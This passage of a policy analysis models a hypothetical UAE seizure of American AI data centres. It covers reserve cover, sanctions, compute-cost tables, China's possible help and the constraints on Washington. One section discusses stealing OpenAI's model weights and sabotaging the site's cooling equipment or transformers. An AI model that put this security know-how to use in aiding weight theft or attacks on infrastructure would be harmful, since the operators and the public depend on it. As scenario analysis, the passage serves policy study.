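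The UAE's swap line with the People's Bank of China is still 35 billion yuan, or $5.2 billion. Adding it to the earlier formula gives

weeks of cover = (R(1 − b) + S) / f

where S is the usable part of the swap line and the other letters mean the same as before. With $54 billion of unblocked reserves and an outflow of $5 billion, cover rises from 10.8 weeks to 11.8. If the UAE could draw only 27 per cent of the line, the share now active in Argentina's, it would gain two days. Even the full week is optimistic, because it assumes that people who want dollars will accept yuan. Saudi Arabia's line would add about a week and a half to its 18 weeks, if the two central banks have renewed it.

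The three ties could supply the following over the same year:

| Stage | BRICS | SCO | mBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First days | A call for restraint, if all members agree | A hearing, if members invite the UAE | Payments with yuan that Emirati banks already hold |
| First weeks | No money, because the UAE is outside the reserve fund | No money, because the development bank does not exist | Chinese food and machinery, for as long as the yuan lasts |
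| First months | Possibly a small loan from the New Development Bank | Contacts with officials in China and Central Asia | About $0.9bn a week at the platform's recent pace, if it carried only Emirati trade |
| First year | More summits and perhaps more trade in local currencies | Possibly a place in its planned computing centres | A larger share of trade with China, if Beijing allows it |

mBridge is the only one of the three that could move much money, and it would do so on China's terms.

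### The prize and the exposure

The frozen reserves would be worth far more than the hardware. The table also gives the estimated cost of renting the same computing power for 11 weeks, at an illustrative price of $2 an hour per H100 equivalent.

| | 200 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $7.6bn | $37.9bn |
| Capital cost as a share of $270bn in reserves | 3% | 14% |
| Cost of renting the same capacity for 11 weeks | $0.9bn | $7.5bn |
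| Frozen reserves per dollar of hardware | $28 | $6 |

The UAE would gain even less from a takeover than these figures imply, because G42 probably owns the chips already. The UAE would gain the use of the chips but not their full value, and it would lose the rent that OpenAI pays. At $2 an hour, the rent would be about $4.4 billion a year for the first 200 MW.

The UAE might get its reserves back in a settlement, as Iran partly did in 1981. But the table also leaves out lost trade, damage to Dubai's banks and the wealth funds' frozen American assets. Those losses could easily exceed whatever the UAE recovered.

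A larger campus makes a takeover more tempting, but even if Stargate UAE reached 1 GW, its hardware would cost less than a fifth of the money frozen in this example. For a takeover to be worthwhile, the host would have to value the compute at several times its price.

### Could a few months of compute be decisive?

A host might take over American compute if it believed that a few months of intense computing could produce an AI system able to speed up research, break into foreign networks or design better weapons. It might not be able to rent the computing power, because no American company would knowingly provide it for that purpose. The host would need to hold out for only 11 weeks, and the chips would easily last that long. Its leaders might hope to negotiate for their reserves afterwards from a much stronger position.

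In simple terms, the gamble makes sense if

q × A > C

where q is the chance that the compute brings a decisive advantage, A is the value of that advantage and C is the cost of the sanctions. If C is $216 billion and q is 1 per cent, A must exceed $21.6 trillion, around 40 times the UAE's yearly economic output. A government that expected superhuman AI within months might accept those odds. With q at 20 per cent, A would need to be only about $1.1 trillion.

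Eleven weeks of computing at the site would be enough to train a powerful model, but not to match what the leading American companies can do in 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, the site's first 200 MW can perform about 5 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would complete about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 77 days, dozens of times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

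American technology companies would continue to have far more compute than the UAE. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest of them to spend about $670 billion this year on computing clusters. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would cost about 1 per cent of that, and the full gigawatt less than 6 per cent. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025. Any method that let the UAE get ahead with one site would probably let an American company get further with many sites, unless the UAE had discovered it first and kept it secret.

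Training would also need people. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists studied there, compared with more than half of Saudi Arabia's. Abu Dhabi has some experience from training its own models, but running a cluster of this size is difficult even for experienced teams. A few departures at the wrong moment could stop work for weeks, and eleven weeks leaves little time to find replacements.

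The most plausible way for the host to benefit quickly from a takeover is to copy OpenAI's most advanced model and run it from the first day, instead of training its own. A model's "weights", the numbers set during training, are a file that a thief can copy. Brookings lists their theft among the main risks of data centres abroad. A stolen model running on 253,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of many thousands of programmers and researchers.

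Whether a takeover worked would depend on what OpenAI had stored at the site and how well it had protected the encryption keys. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends that Washington keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and provide less powerful computing to other partners. If OpenAI followed that advice, the host might find only older models. Even with the newest model, the host would have no lead over the United States, where OpenAI would have the same model and far more chips. The host could gain a large advantage over a neighbour such as Iran, but it would be fighting that neighbour without American help.

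Chinese engineers could solve many of these problems. They know how to train large models on Nvidia chips, and CSIS notes that China leads in models that anyone can download. Accepting China's help would make the chips easiest for the host to use, but it is also the step most likely to bring the harshest sanctions. China would then share in any advantage and might keep most of it.

The host would also have to protect the site. Brookings warns that damage to cooling equipment, transformers or generators can shut down a large cluster. Washington could therefore end the run early through sabotage or an air strike. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE is planning smaller, hardened sites to protect future compute from Iran. Those sites would be harder to disable, but training one model across several sites is more difficult.

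### What might restrain Washington

The United States needs the UAE more than it needed Libya or Russia when it froze their reserves. American aircraft use Al Dhafra, an air base near Abu Dhabi, and American warships regularly call at Dubai's port of Jebel Ali. When the Commerce Department eased export controls in July, it cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. If an administration froze Emirati reserves during the war, it could lose access to the base and the port when it most needed them.

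But the UAE needs the partnership too. Its air defences depend heavily on American interceptors, and Washington could slow deliveries without freezing any Emirati assets. BRICS, the SCO and mBridge could not replace those interceptors, and Russia, which also makes air-defence missiles, needs its own for the war in Ukraine. If Iran was still attacking, the UAE might give way before its reserves ran out.

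Washington would be reluctant to ban all payments because of oil, especially with the Strait of Hormuz unsafe. It could exempt oil, as it did for Russian energy payments in 2022. The UAE would then keep earning about $1.5 billion a week at 2024 prices and volumes. If Washington let it spend the money, this income could offset almost a third of the assumed outflow and extend 11 weeks of cover to about 15. Washington could instead require buyers to pay into a restricted account, in which case the UAE would gain much less.

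Gulf money gives American companies a reason to oppose sanctions. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to OpenAI. In November 2026, regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI would therefore have to choose between punishing the government that had expelled it and keeping some of its largest potential investors. But the UAE could easily withdraw its promise, and Washington could freeze any money that had already arrived.

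President Trump might hesitate to sanction G42 for personal reasons. Just Security reports that Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, paid about $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had set up with relatives of the president's envoy, Steve Witkoff. But the purchase could also lead Congress to demand harsher measures, and a later president would have no such tie.

Together these restraints make an immediate reserve freeze unlikely for most kinds of takeover. They would be much weaker if China gained access, because the main argument for sending chips to the Gulf was that it would keep the region tied to American technology. Washington would also want to deter other countries that host American compute from doing the same.

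### What China might pay for

China would have several reasons to help. It could gain access to chips that American export controls keep out of the country and perhaps see how OpenAI builds its systems. A rescue in yuan would move more oil trade into that currency. The rescue would also show other American partners that they could break with Washington and survive.

A full rescue would take $206 billion, the gap between the UAE's unfrozen reserves and the $260 billion it would need to last a year at an outflow of $5 billion a week. That is about 40 times the UAE's swap line and 27 times the cost of the first 200 MW of hardware. China could afford it, with more than $3 trillion in official reserves. But the UAE would need much of the money in dollars, and the Chinese banks that sent them would risk American sanctions.

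China could get most of what it wanted without the much greater expense of defending the dirham. It might lend the UAE enough yuan to buy Chinese food and machinery, perhaps a few billion dollars a month, in exchange for several months of computing time. It could also pay generously for the chips. Brookings notes that some standalone data-centre chips are portable enough to smuggle, though newer ones often come in heavy racks that are harder to move unnoticed.

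Beijing also has reasons to stay out. Its truce with Washington, which helped to end the Nexperia export curbs, protects far more trade than China has with the UAE. Chinese banks have already refused Russian payments because they wanted to keep their access to dollars. China might also distrust a government that had just broken its agreement with an American partner.

The most likely help is diplomatic. China could ask Washington to ease sanctions on the UAE as part of a wider trade deal, as the United States did for Nexperia's customers. China would lose little by asking, and it could request computing time from the UAE in return. But Washington would expect a concession, and Beijing might prefer to use its concessions to help its own companies.

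### Could the ties offset milder penalties?

An order giving Emirati users priority would probably lead to bargaining rather than sanctions. OpenAI would lose part of its capacity but might accept this to keep the rest. Washington could delay the next chips until the UAE backed down. Ties to BRICS, the SCO and mBridge would help little, because nobody would have blocked the UAE's payments and no BRICS or SCO country could replace the delayed Nvidia chips.

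The ties could help most under state administration. If Washington blocked G42 and Khazna but left the central bank and the large banks alone, the UAE would still have its dollars. The two companies could pay for Chinese cables, cooling equipment and construction materials through mBridge, using a small bank with little American business. The platform could easily handle a few hundred million dollars a year in such payments. BRICS governments might also call the sanctions excessive, which could make it easier for their companies to keep working with G42.

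Washington could respond by removing every Emirati company from the approved chip list and forbidding Nvidia to service the site, withholding chips and support that those suppliers don't have. The UAE could manage for a year or two, but G42 would fall steadily behind competitors buying new hardware. The damage would be greater if G42 had kept its reported promise to become an American company with mostly American investors, because the takeover would also turn those investors against it.

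If the UAE expelled the American companies, the result would depend on whether Washington extended sanctions beyond the companies involved. If it threatened only a few banks, the UAE could move some of their business to others and pay for more Chinese goods in yuan. If it threatened First Abu Dhabi Bank or the central bank, the sums would quickly become too large to handle this way. The UAE could lower that risk by compensating the American companies and letting them erase their data before they left. It would then have a better chance of keeping the chips, but would lose the AI models that might have made the chips decisive.
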